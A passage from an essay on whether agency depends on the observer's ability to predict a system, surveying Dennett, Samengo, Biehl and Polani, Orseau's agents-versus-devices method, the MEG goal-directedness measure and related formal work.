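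Demski also considers defining an agent as anything that has Vingean agency from some perspective. Ants have very little of it from his own perspective, because he understands how they find the food in his house. But he can easily take a more naive perspective from which ants simply find food, and he usually does because it saves effort. Ants are therefore agents under this definition, despite what he knows about them. This is the weaker version of usefulness, which only requires that somebody find the description useful.

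*Relative Abstracted Agency*, a LessWrong post by a user called Audere, divides a similar spectrum into five strategies that a modeler may use to predict a target:

| Strategy | What the modeler mainly relies on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Terminalizing | Which outcomes the target prefers | An amateur predicting the result of a game against Stockfish, a very strong chess program |
| Projecting | What the modeler would do with the target's goals and resources | A competent player facing a chess program that he has a small chance of beating |
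| Psychologizing | The same, adjusted for the target's own tendencies and weaknesses | Kasparov offering material to steer the computer Deep Blue into a positional game, where he thought it was weak |
| Mechanizing | Processes specific to the target, as in an engineering problem | People setting up a fungus to solve a maze |
| Simulating | A detailed simulation of the target | AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power |

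The *Brawl* player went from psychologizing his friends to mechanizing them as he learned their habits. Against the champion, he could predict little more than the result.

Audere also proposes a way to measure a target's relative abstracted agency. Suppose a modeler can choose one yes-or-no question to ask about either the target's physical state or its utility function, which ranks outcomes by how much the target prefers them. SIM is the value to the modeler of the answer about physical state, TERM is the value of the answer about preferences, and relative abstracted agency is TERM/SIM. This ratio should be below one for a rock and above one for a superintelligent machine. When a commenter asked how to separate the two kinds of question, Audere had only a tentative suggestion.

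An observer who already knows the complete physical state, and can compute everything from it, gains no predictive value from either bit. TERM/SIM is then zero divided by zero, so the ratio can't be used to determine whether the target is an agent for the observer the argument is about.

Audere notes that having less information tends to favor the agent-like strategies, but doesn't always. A modeler may treat something as a mechanism until new information suggests that it acts purposefully. For example, someone who mistakes a stick insect for a twig will see more agency in it after learning that it is an insect.

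### Martians on Wall Street

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the argument as an objection to Dennett. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) claims that being a true believer is nothing more than being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. Nozick imagined Martians who understand us the way clever engineers understand thermostats. They can follow every particle on Wall Street and predict, days ahead, the ink marks that will record the closing Dow Jones average, without needing to think of anyone as wanting to sell. If we aren't believers from their point of view, then whether we are believers seems to depend on who is observing us.

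Dennett finds it intolerable that something could be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. He admits that he has sometimes invited this reading of his view, and he wants to discourage it. He argues that we can choose whether to take up the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective matter. The stance works on human beings, and it would still work if cleverer observers, such as Martians, never used it.

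He then argues that the Martians would miss a real pattern in the world. Suppose one of them watches a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predicts the exact motions of his fingers as he dials and the exact vibrations of his vocal cords. It could still fail to see that countless other motions and vibrations, even those of a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market.

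Dennett makes the point again with a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. Both hear Mrs. Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She says that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and asks the caller to pick up some wine and drive carefully. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but has to calculate an enormous number of interactions, including the braking at a junction five miles away that prevents a collision. The human's success would seem like magic to the Martian.

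Dennett himself points out a flaw in the story. A Martian who competes against a human is already treating that human as someone who has beliefs and wants to win. Disguising the human as a Martian might avoid this problem, but the Martians would still have to think of themselves and each other as having beliefs and desires. So they have the concepts of belief and desire, and at most fail to apply them to us.

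The Martians could perhaps make up for what they are missing by using unlimited computing power to work out what would have happened if the broker had moved his fingers differently. They would find that the market responds in the same way every time. But they would still fail to understand something about the market unless they noticed what all these variations have in common, which amounts to discovering what it is to place an order. So the human description seems to add to their understanding, although it doesn't improve their predictions. The observer-relative argument starts from descriptions that help us predict or explain, then assumes that someone who doesn't need help with prediction doesn't need help with explanation either.

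### A chess player in a predictable world

We can predict almost anything from the intentional stance if we attribute the right beliefs and desires to it. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room. If we say it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett doesn't count the lectern as an agent because we already knew it would stay put, so the stance gave us no new predictive power. But the Martians already know what we will do, so by this test we wouldn't count as agents to them either. Dennett needs a standard of comparison that doesn't depend on what the observer knows.

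*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) proposes a test for whether a pattern is real. We can always transmit a picture made of 900 black or white dots by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. Dennett calls this list the bit map. If the dots form black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. If the dots are random, no description is shorter than the bit map. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Creatures with different senses might see patterns that we can't, and those patterns would have existed before anyone saw them.

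He applies this to the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, in which every event is perfectly predictable. Life takes place on a grid of square cells, each on or off, and time advances in steps. Each cell has eight neighbors. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on at the next step. Otherwise it will be off. Anyone who knows the state of the whole grid can use this rule to work out all its future states.

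Some arrangements of cells hold together and move across the grid, and in principle one could build a general-purpose computer out of them. Dennett cites an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take about 10¹³ cells, which would need a screen three kilometers across if each cell were a millimeter wide. Suppose this computer is running a chess program that plays against itself. One observer applies the rule to every cell and predicts everything without error. Another realizes that the machine is playing chess, works out White's best move, and predicts the group of cells that will represent it. She may be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and break the machine, but she doesn't have to compute a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps.

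This chess player is a fully predictable agent if anything is, but the argument implies that it isn't an agent at all for the first observer. By Dennett's criterion, the chess pattern is real for both observers because the chess description is far more efficient than the bit map, even though the first observer doesn't need that description.

The criterion less clearly excludes the lectern. "It wants to stay put" is much shorter than a list of the lectern's positions at every moment, and hardly longer than "it stays put." We probably have to add that a description in terms of beliefs and desires must be shorter than the shortest description that leaves them out. This is true for the chess player but not for the lectern, and the comparison doesn't depend on what any particular observer knows.

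Dennett does leave the observer some choice. Suppose Jones bets on the next dot using a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated pattern, makes fewer errors and works harder. Both can get rich, so both patterns are real. Similarly, two interpretations of a person's beliefs might predict her about equally well overall but disagree in particular cases, and there might be no further fact about which was right. The observer would then choose on practical grounds. We therefore have some choice about which pattern to use, but a pattern still exists when somebody can compute the dots. Millhouse (2021) thinks it is unclear how far Dennett's account is committed to realism. He proposes a test with stronger commitments, on which a system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can compute the interpretation of the system as having that pattern.

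John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, suggests in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) that Dennett's justification of concepts like belief may be "overly pragmatist". He thinks these concepts have meaning only within approximate theories, and that our ordinary understanding doesn't settle how to apply them outside the range of those theories. If so, there may be no answer to whether we are agents for the Martians. McCarthy also says that intentional systems have to be the way they are to achieve their goals with the information and computing power available to them. Those limits belong to the system, so they don't depend on who is observing it.

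### The helium balloon

A commenter raised a related objection to Demski. Someone who has never seen a helium balloon could predict that it will rise by using the densities of the gases and Archimedes' principle. With enough computing power, they could instead add up the forces from all the individual molecules. The second method doesn't use density, but that isn't a problem for the concept. Every higher-level concept becomes dispensable to someone who can easily compute the lower level, so it is no surprise that agency does too.

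Demski replied that he was concerned with the state of the theory. Expected utility theory is in many ways our best-developed account of agency, but it has little connection to other ideas about optimization that should be closely tied to it. He thinks this may be partly because the theory omits the observer's uncertainty. He compares this to studying balloons without the concept of entropy. We would understand a balloon's atoms and notice that its size depends on the temperature, but we couldn't connect the two, because thermodynamics needs some notion of uncertainty.

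This is a reasonable point about what a theory of agency should include, and the formal measures that account for the observer's limited knowledge or computing power can be seen as attempts to apply it. But it doesn't show that agency disappears for an observer who has no uncertainty. A being that could track every molecule in a balloon might not need the concept of temperature, but the balloon would still shrink in a freezer.

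### Drawing the boundary

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, also starts from entropy but has a different reason for bringing in the observer. When a system pursues a goal, many starting points lead to a few end points. For example, a football that could start anywhere in the stadium ends up in the net. Samengo describes this narrowing as a fall in entropy. But the laws of physics are reversible, so a complete description of the universe never loses information about how things began. In that description, entropy is always zero and there is no goal-directed behavior.

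Her main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that controls a small door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules through from right to left but not from left to right, until all the gas is on the left. The entropy of the gas alone falls, and Samengo says it is rather accurate to describe the gas as wanting to shrink. The entropy of the gas and the demon together stays constant, because the demon's memory now holds the information about where the molecules started. So whether we find a goal depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. She also says that plants grow because we define a plant as the stuff that grows every spring and leave out the dirt on the ground in autumn.

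According to Samengo, we draw boundaries in this way because it makes prediction easier. We can't represent everything that happens in a dog's brain, so we say that the dog wants to bury its bone. If Maxwell's demon didn't work on weekends, the simple model of the gas would become less accurate and we might need a more complicated one. She conjectures that brains create selves on the same principles, so each of us is partly an agent that our own brain has picked out.

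Agency can depend on where an observer draws a boundary without depending on the observer's ignorance. Someone who knew the position of every molecule could still draw the boundary around the gas and calculate that the gas would end up on the left from any starting arrangement. Samengo's reason therefore doesn't support the conclusion that agency disappears for a perfect predictor. She herself concludes that purposeful agents don't exist in themselves and are mental constructs of observers. This seems too strong, because we choose the boundary but not whether entropy falls inside it. She accepts that the tree of life develops whether or not anyone interprets it.

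Her criterion also attributes goals to many systems. A marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, so the bottom would count as its goal. Samengo says that observers don't ascribe purpose to a system when they can see an obvious source of its order. That may explain why the marble doesn't seem to be an agent, but it doesn't show that the marble isn't one.

### Knowing how the robot works

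The programmer who wrote the food-hunting robot knows exactly how it works and still calls it an agent. This can fit the claim that we call things agents only when it helps us, because knowing how a program works is different from predicting its every act. He presumably doesn't run the code in his head, so when he expects the robot to reach the food, he may be relying on its goal to save himself the trouble. In his comments, McCarthy makes a similar point about thermostats. What people know about a thermostat is often easiest to express in terms of beliefs and goals, even though repairmen think about its design and physics.

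If the programmer had a printed list of every movement the robot will make tomorrow, the robot's goal would no longer help him predict anything. He would probably still say that the robot was going to hunt for food, and with good reason, since it would change course if someone moved the food. He knows this from the code, because the list covers only what will actually happen.

A mechanical description can even have a goal, or something like one, built into it. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, compares how different fields describe a slime mold, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest path through a maze to food. He says that developmental biologists see clear goal-directed behavior, while cognitive scientists would probably deny that it is an agent, because it has no working memory and no mental representation of a goal. Hallgren concludes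 that ascribing agency is a way of compressing behavior, chosen for its predictive power, and that it does not discover inherent properties. But consider the equation he gives for how control theorists model the mold, in which ρᵢ is the density of living material in segment *i* of its network of tubes:

*d*ρᵢ/*dt* = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β Σⱼ(ρⱼ − ρᵢ)

The first term, with strength α, moves the density towards a set point, ρᵢ*. The second, with strength β, spreads material between connected segments. An observer could use this equation to predict the mold's behavior without mentioning hunger or food, but the prediction would still use the set point, which the mold tends to restore.

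A set point in an equation doesn't prove that something has a goal. A cup of coffee cools according to an equation much like the first term, with room temperature as the set point, but few people think the coffee is trying to reach that temperature. A commenter on the 2015 LessWrong post suggests that purpose requires a system to use energy on the task, as a dog does when it follows its master and iron filings don't when they follow a magnet.

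Dennett looks instead at how closely a system's inner organization fits its surroundings. A simple thermostat's control mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that its states are about heat. If the thermostat could also see that people were shivering, infer from geography that Winnipeg is cold in December, and buy its own fuel, its mechanism would suit fewer other jobs. With enough such additions, it becomes hard to interpret its states as being about anything except keeping that room warm. Both suggestions are open to dispute, but each makes agency depend on how the system works, which the engineer can find out more easily than the guest.

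## Formal measures of agency relative to an observer

The engineer and the guest can't settle their argument about the thermostat unless they agree on what counts as evidence. Several researchers have proposed formal measures of agency that include the observer's knowledge or assumptions in the calculation.

Suppose an experimenter gives an animal ten choices between left and right. Each time, she puts food on a randomly chosen side, and the animal goes to the food. On one measure, none of its turns counts as an action for an observer who can see the food, but on another, they are as goal-directed as ten turns can be.

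### Actions the observer can't foresee

Unlike a stone, an agent makes things happen. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) points out that this distinction is hard to keep if the laws of physics determine everything, because that seems to leave nothing for the agent to do. He still thinks regions of space that contain humans must differ somehow from regions that don't, if only because they are usually much more dangerous. His thesis defines action and perception for patterns in simple artificial universes but doesn't define the pursuit of goals.

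An earlier paper takes up an easier question, which is what would look like an agent to somebody watching. Biehl and Polani (2015), in *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness*, imagine an observer who receives one observation after another and has a memory. He sees an apparent action when the same observation comes up twice, with his memory in the same state, and something different follows. Nothing he saw or remembered explains the difference, so he suspects a hidden mechanism, and Biehl and Polani assume that he interprets every such sign as an action. They measure the amount of apparent action by the conditional entropy

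H(S′ | S, M),

which is the average uncertainty about the next observation S′ that remains when one knows the current observation S and the memory state M. It is zero if these always settle what comes next.

A ball in flight does not appear to act if the observer remembers where it was a moment ago. Its last two positions give its momentum, and its position and momentum determine the rest of the flight. To an observer with no memory, a ball thrown straight up would appear to act, because it passes each height twice, once rising and once falling, so the same observation can be followed by different motions.

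Noise would also count as action under this definition, so Biehl and Polani add a requirement of apparent goal-directedness. They define this as the compressibility of the whole sequence, measured by how many bits a program such as gzip saves. A speck of dust jostled by molecules is unpredictable from moment to moment, but its path hardly compresses. The ball's path compresses well, but the ball performs no actions. A thief guessing a safe's combination meets both requirements. His attempts all start from the same position and continue differently, and they follow a pattern because he never tries a combination twice.

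A fully predictable system fails because it performs no apparent actions. This seems to be the closest formal counterpart to the LessWrong argument, although Biehl and Polani claim to measure only appearances. If the thief works through the combinations in numerical order, an observer who remembers the last one can predict the next. The observer sees no actions, although the thief is just as keen to open the safe.

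The formula also has a technical weakness. An observer who keeps a complete diary never has his memory in the same state twice, so he never sees one situation lead to two results. The entropy is therefore zero even for the speck of dust, which he can't predict at all. The formula distinguishes remembering the past from being able to predict from it only when the observer's memory is limited enough for its states to repeat.

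Compressibility is also a doubtful substitute for having a goal. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) starts from nearly the opposite intuition, that we don't consider something an agent if a short formula describes its behavior. The combined test can also give awkward results, as it does for the animal in the experiment. An observer who can't see the food can't foresee the turns, but finds no pattern in them because they follow the random placing of the food, and so would have to class the animal with the speck of dust. An observer who sees the food before each turn finds a pattern, but can then foresee everything except what the experimenter will do, so the turns contain no apparent actions.

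Some later work keeps the idea of a gap in prediction but locates part of it inside the system. In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) distinguish an external gap, between a system's own dynamics and the observer's model of them, from an internal gap, between the state a system anticipates and the state that results. Their example of the internal gap is a bacterium that swims towards sugars and amino acids, which normally signal good conditions. When these become so concentrated that they upset its balance of water or acidity, the bacterium's state no longer matches the one it anticipated, and it moves away. A scientist who learned everything about the bacterium would close the external gap, but the bacterium would go on correcting its own errors. On this definition, perfect prediction seems to remove only part of what makes something an agent.

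Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, also connect agency with a loss of predictability. They define a quantity called bi-predictability for any interaction between a system and its environment, and report a proof that it can't exceed 0.5 in classical systems and is lower once the system selects actions. Even if the proof is correct, it wouldn't show that unpredictability is a sign of agency, because noise presumably lowers bi-predictability too.

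### Agent models against device models

According to the observer-relative argument, we call something an agent when that helps us more than a mechanical description does. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a calculation. Their observer has two families of models. A device model maps inputs and past outputs directly to the next output. An agent model names a goal and assumes that the system mostly does whatever serves that goal best. The observer gives the two families even odds at the start and spreads his belief over the models within each family. If G is the average probability that the agent models gave to the observed behavior, and D is the same for the device models, then

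P(agent) = G / (G + D).

To use this formula, the observer must know the system's inputs and outputs, have a list of possible goals, and know enough about the environment to work out which action best serves each goal.

Orseau and colleagues first apply the idea informally to three of Dennett's examples. "It wants to reach the ground" is a poor description of a falling stone because it doesn't explain the parabolic path, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the room near 20°C" are about equally simple. The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, which can play well just by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is very short.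 A system can therefore be purely reactive and in principle entirely predictable, and still count as an agent.

They then tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. Each device model bases the next step on the last step and whatever is in front of the triangle. The agent models have only four goals, one for each balloon. The table gives the surprise for each family of models, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the family assigned to the path. Lower is better, and each unit of difference multiplies the odds in favor of the lower-scoring family by about 2.7.

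| Path of the triangle | Surprise, device models | Surprise, agent models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
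| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (0.92) |

The device models leave almost the same total surprise for the circles as for the straight path to a balloon. The straight path still counts as an agent's because the goal predicts it even better, so on this measure a path can be predicted well mechanically and still count as an agent's. Being unpredictable doesn't make a path count as an agent's either, since neither family of models can explain the random path and the device models do slightly better.

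The wall-follower is the closest case to an observer finding out the rule. Orseau and colleagues say that it seems to lose its agency once a simple reactive rule describes it, although one may be tempted to think it wants to avoid walls. Their calculation doesn't quite show this, because avoiding walls was not on the list of goals, so the agent models could only represent the path as a very bad way of reaching a balloon.

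Whether the triangle that switched goals is classified as an agent can depend heavily on the observer's assumptions. The figure of 30.3 comes from agent models that may occasionally switch goals. With agent models that must keep one goal throughout, the surprise is 92.1, and the device models predict the path much better. The same path is therefore classified as almost certainly an agent's if the observer allows for changes of goal, and almost certainly a device's if not. Xu and Rivera (2024) note in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that all these tests were small, and Orseau and colleagues left open how well the results match human judgments.

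### What a lookup table should cost

The same calculation for the animal and its food takes only a few lines. Say that the agent model gives each turn towards the food a probability of 0.9, and that the rival model is a coin, which gives every turn 0.5. With even odds at the start, the probability of an agent after ten turns towards the food is

0.9¹⁰ / (0.9¹⁰ + 0.5¹⁰) = 0.3487 / (0.3487 + 0.0010) ≈ 0.997.

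Now replace the coin with a lookup table that gives each turn the animal made a probability of 0.99. The animal has done nothing different, but the result is

0.3487 / (0.3487 + 0.9044) ≈ 0.28.

It looks as though a good enough mechanical prediction has removed most of the animal's agency. But somebody could write a table like this for any behavior after seeing it, and the observer has treated the table as no less likely in advance than a simple goal. Orseau and colleagues' theoretical version of the method avoids this by giving a description that is ℓ bits long a prior weight of 2^−ℓ. If the table is ten bits longer than the agent model, its weight falls by a factor of 1,024, and the agent model recovers:

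0.3487 / (0.3487 + 0.9044/1024) ≈ 0.997.

It is reasonable to count the table as ten bits if it lists the ten turns, since each left or right takes one bit. Such a list can't predict an eleventh turn without another entry. But a table with only two rows, "food on the left, go left" and "food on the right, go right", would also fit the turns. If we count this table as two bits, the probability of an agent is about 0.61.

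If the agent model also assigns each turn a probability of 0.99, it makes the same predictions as the two-row table. The probability that the animal is an agent then stays at 0.8 however many turns we watch, because the models differ only in their penalty for length. Wanting the food and following the two-row rule produce the same turns in this apparatus, but a perturbation test can distinguish them. Suppose the experimenter adds a barrier so that the route to food on the left starts with a right turn. The two-row table predicts that the animal will go left and get stuck, while the agent model predicts that it will go right, provided it can see the barrier.

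Someone still has to choose which description to penalize for extra complexity. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the same arithmetic but penalizes the agent description instead. It considers an AI system that models the world as variables with a few direct causal links between them. Adding an agent with goals to such a model takes extra instructions, and ten extra bits of these make the theory 1,024 times less likely before any evidence is considered. Both penalties can be right because the starting points differ. Orseau and colleagues' agent models have planning built in and only have to specify a goal, while a description that starts from causes and effects alone must also specify the planner.

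Orseau and colleagues recognize the difficulty. If the observer ignores computing time, some device programs will contain a general planner plus a goal, so he can redescribe any agent as a device by adding only the planner's fixed length to the program. Penalizing slow programs makes this redescription much less useful, but then nearly everything may look like an agent, because agent models are still not penalized for planning. They suggest compensating by, for example, counting the length of the goal twice. This is a makeshift fix, and they give no argument for the factor of two in particular.

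### How much better than chance a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, leave mechanical descriptions out of the comparison. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness or MEG, compares a goal's predictions with pure chance. It needs a model of how something with a given goal would behave, and they don't want to assume that only perfect agents have goals. So for every level of success that is possible, they take the most random behavior that achieves it. The measure uses whichever of these predicts the actual behavior best:

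MEG = max E[log *p*(choice) − log(1/*n*)],

where *p* is the model's probability for the choice, *n* is the number of options, and the average runs over what the system actually does. For a series of choices, one adds up the terms.

Their example is a mouse that smells cheese on its left or right and then goes left or right. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model gives this a probability of 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 if each direction is given a probability of 0.5, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the most that one choice between two options allows. Our animal therefore gets the maximum score for its ten turns, about 6.9, whether or not anybody has a lookup table.

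MacDermott and colleagues prove that completely random behavior scores zero, and so does any system with respect to a goal it can't affect. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score. In one experiment they computed the best policy for crossing a small grid beside a cliff, and then enlarged the target area. The score for the true goal fell, because more ways of moving now did well and success was weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the policy headed for the nearest squares of the target and so looked like a determined attempt to reach just those squares.

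To use this measure, the observer has to decide which variables are choices and which might be goals, and must be able to try out other policies in the same environment, so a record of behavior isn't enough.

A fully predictable system can get the top score without doing anything very impressive. For example, if a heater is stuck on and the only choices are on and off, always being on is the uniquely best way to make the room as hot as possible, so the heater scores the maximum for that goal. The measure rules out chance but doesn't account for the possibility that the switch is broken. Orseau and colleagues' method could account for it, and "always on" is a very short device description.

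An agent that fails every time also gets the top score. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, because its failures are no more likely to be accidental than another mouse's successes. If we treat each round of Wooldridge's story as a choice between inspecting the burrow and pulling the cricket in, the wasp always makes the choice that keeps the cricket out, so she is maximally goal-directed with respect to getting it in. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for behavior that does worse than chance, which would fit the wasp's case better.

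There is also a danger that every predictable system will turn out to have a goal. MacDermott and colleagues admit that any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed with respect to its own actions, if we allow goals such as "do exactly this". McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove a general result of this kind. They define a goal by an environment together with a condition for success, and show that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is the only best policy for some such goal. One half is easy to see in outline, since we can define success as doing exactly what the policy does. For the other half, imagine a policy that sometimes chooses between two acts at random. It can't be the only best one, because always choosing one of those acts must do at least as well. (The result can fail when the policy has to be the best of a limited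 class, such as policies without memory.)

If an observer can predict a system with certainty from its inputs, there is always some goal from which they could have made the same predictions. This counts against the idea that a fully predictable system cannot have goals. But the result also applies to stones, and McGregor and colleagues doubt that behavior can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle. One remedy, which MacDermott and colleagues use, is to exclude a system's own actions from the possible goals. They mention penalizing complicated goals as an alternative, which again raises the question of how heavily to penalize a description for its complexity.

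Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise further objections in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. In one of their cases the maze has no cheese, and in another the mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes. Random wandering is then as good as any other strategy, and they worry that the mouse will count as seeking the cheese or the black hole. But the definition seems to give the right answer in both cases.

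If every path leads to the same result, a mouse with that goal can only be modeled as moving at random, so every mouse scores zero. The remaining objection is that a score of zero can't distinguish a mouse that doesn't care from one that wants something it can't influence.

Their point about how specifically to define a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and in a simple maze all three goals predict the same turns. They also describe two mice that watch each other while looking for the cheese. MEG models a single agent whose surroundings don't respond strategically, and the exact calculations for mice that anticipate each other quickly become too large to carry out.

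### Predicting from the goal and from the mechanism

For an observer who can see the food, the animal's turns contain no apparent actions, yet they get the highest possible MEG score. The results differ because only MEG depends on the source of a prediction. Biehl and Polani's entropy is zero whenever the observer knows what comes next, whether he worked it out from a wiring diagram or from the animal's hunger. MEG counts only predictions that come from the goal, so what anyone knows about the wiring doesn't affect the score.

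Neither measure matches the observer-relative argument very well, because that argument concerns only mechanical prediction. Biehl and Polani's definition goes further, since it implies that even the competent adult performs no actions when we predict her sums. MEG doesn't go as far, because a thermostat has the same score for the guest and the engineer if they consider the same choices and goals. The engineer has no reason to lower that score after learning about the metal strip.

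Orseau and colleagues' method is the one that compares the two kinds of prediction. Even here, the engineer's perfect knowledge doesn't reduce the measured agency to zero. Suppose he ignores the length of descriptions, and both the goal and the mechanism predict every act with certainty. Then G and D are both one, and the probability of an agent stays at one half, where he started, so the comparison gives him no evidence either way. To decide between them, he has to take account of length or computing time, much as Dennett does in "Real Patterns".

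### Four choices before any measurement

Before doing any of these calculations, somebody has to decide what the system is and what it could be aiming at. Abel and colleagues argue that these decisions are arbitrary, and that any measurement of agency is therefore relative to a "reference frame". A frame consists of four commitments, one for each condition in their definition of agency.

The observer has to draw a boundary between the agent and its environment. When a person explores a room with a stick, we might count the stick as part of the person or as part of the room. Likewise, we might draw a learning program's boundary around its whole neural network and its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers. Quantities such as the best policy can change with the boundary.

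The observer also needs a set of causal variables to say whether the system is the source of its actions. Abel and colleagues claim that in some cases one plausible set of variables reveals an agent and another doesn't. They draw on Kenton and colleagues, whose causal test for agents is explicitly relative to the choice of variables.

An observer who attributes goals to a system has to say what counts as a meaningful goal. A reward function that gives zero for everything makes all behavior equally good, so it is consistent with anything a system does. An observer could also attribute to a rock the goal of rolling downhill. To exclude such goals, the observer needs a further principle, such as simplicity, maximum entropy or usefulness.

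Finally, the observer must decide which changes in behavior count as adaptation. A system that follows a fixed rule, turning left for one smell and right for another, adapts if any change in output counts. It doesn't adapt under a stricter standard that requires its response to the same smell to change.

For Abel and colleagues, whether a fully predictable system is an agent depends on the chosen frame, and none of the four commitments concerns what the observer can predict. As with Samengo's boundaries, agency could therefore depend on a frame without depending on the observer's ignorance. Prediction would matter if observers chose frames for their predictive usefulness. Abel and colleagues mention this as one possible principle but leave the choice of principle open. They also describe their argument as purely philosophical, and have not yet given a mathematical definition of a frame or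 a formal proof.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that defining agency relative to an observer makes it a property of a perspective and not of the system. That doesn't seem to follow. Speed also depends on a reference frame, yet a train's speed relative to the platform is objective. But physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, and nobody has supplied such rules for agency.

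Kagan and colleagues propose their own test, based on how a system processes information. Class I systems pass their input on, perhaps scaled or with noise. Class II systems transform it by a fixed rule and may have memory. In Class III systems, the rule itself changes as a result of the system's past activity. Kagan and colleagues consider this kind of change necessary for agency, though not sufficient. The test doesn't depend on predictability, since a rule can change in a perfectly predictable way.

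The test's result still depends on the observer's choices. Kagan and colleagues put classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch between on and off, in Class II. Similarly, a learning program's rule changes if we treat its adjustable numbers as part of that rule. If we treat them as part of its memory instead, the program follows a fixed rule for updating its memory and seems to belong in Class II.

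### How free the observer is

The relativist must show more than that observers can choose a frame. If only a few frames are reasonable and they mostly agree, agency depends little on the observer. Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, but their examples mostly show that more than one option is plausible.

Some later work suggests limits on the choice of boundary. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) considers a learning program with two parts, an actor that chooses what to do and a critic that estimates how well the actor is doing. We can treat them as two agents or as one agent that pursues the reward. But the second description is legitimate only because it is a valid abstraction, a simpler causal model that faithfully represents the more detailed one. An observer can't expect this to hold for an arbitrary grouping, such as the actor and a passing cloud. *To Throw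 a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) also makes agency relative to a choice of variables and time spans, but denies that this is "an arbitrary observer effect". The choices are part of specifying what one is describing, and comparisons between systems are fair only if one makes the same choices for both.

Rajcic and Søgaard are more skeptical. They conclude that a score for goal-directedness measures only the relation between a system and the framework used to model it. They also doubt that looking inside the system helps much. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program, a probe, to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. They take this to show that networks can realize the same goal in too many different ways for a probe to recognize it. But the experiment was small, and few people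 would say that these networks, which only sorted points into groups, had goals.

Even if a score describes a relation between a system and an observer, the observer can't choose the result. Once he has set the goals and the penalty for model length, the triangle's path determines which family of models scores better. He could make the animal look like a device by not penalizing the length of lookup tables, but he would then have to do the same for every other system and would find hardly any agents. His tables would also fail whenever someone moved the food in a way they didn't cover.

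How much the observer's choice of language or prior matters depends on the system. For a thermostat, the mechanical and goal-based descriptions are about equally long, so a slight change in the language or prior can change which one is better, and there may be no fact about which is right. For AlphaGo's network, the list of weights is so much longer than the rules of go and the goal of winning that no small change in the language or prior could make the list the better description. The observer could shorten the mechanical description by putting a go-playing planner inside it, but he would then be predicting the network's moves by working out how to win.

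## Experiments on when people see agency

Orseau and colleagues left open how well their verdicts on the moving triangle match people's judgments. Psychologists have been asking people about moving triangles since the 1940s, and more recently about robots and alarm clocks. Their experiments can test the claim that people see less agency in something as it becomes easier to predict, and more as it becomes harder. They measure only apparent agency, so they can't show whether the thermostat is an agent for the engineer.

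Most of the experiments measure the perception of something related to agency, such as having a mind or free will, and they rarely vary unpredictability alone. Travers (1996), in *Programming with Agents*, a dissertation on programming tools for beginners, names three attributes that the word "agent" suggests: purposefulness, autonomy, and the ability to react to outside stimuli. A machine that stops obeying its owner becomes harder to predict but also seems more autonomous, and a robot that breaks the rules to win is surprising but also seems purposeful. Making something less predictable often changes one of these attributes too, and people may be responding to that change.

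### Gadgets with minds of their own

The main evidence for the claim comes from Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*. They think that people want to understand, predict and control their surroundings, and that people know more about human minds than about most other things. So when something puzzles people, they tend to explain it by giving it a humanlike mind. Nicholas Epley, one of the team, uses a car as an example in Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me*. You make no inferences about the car when it starts, but when it doesn't, "then you give it a mind" and get angry at it.

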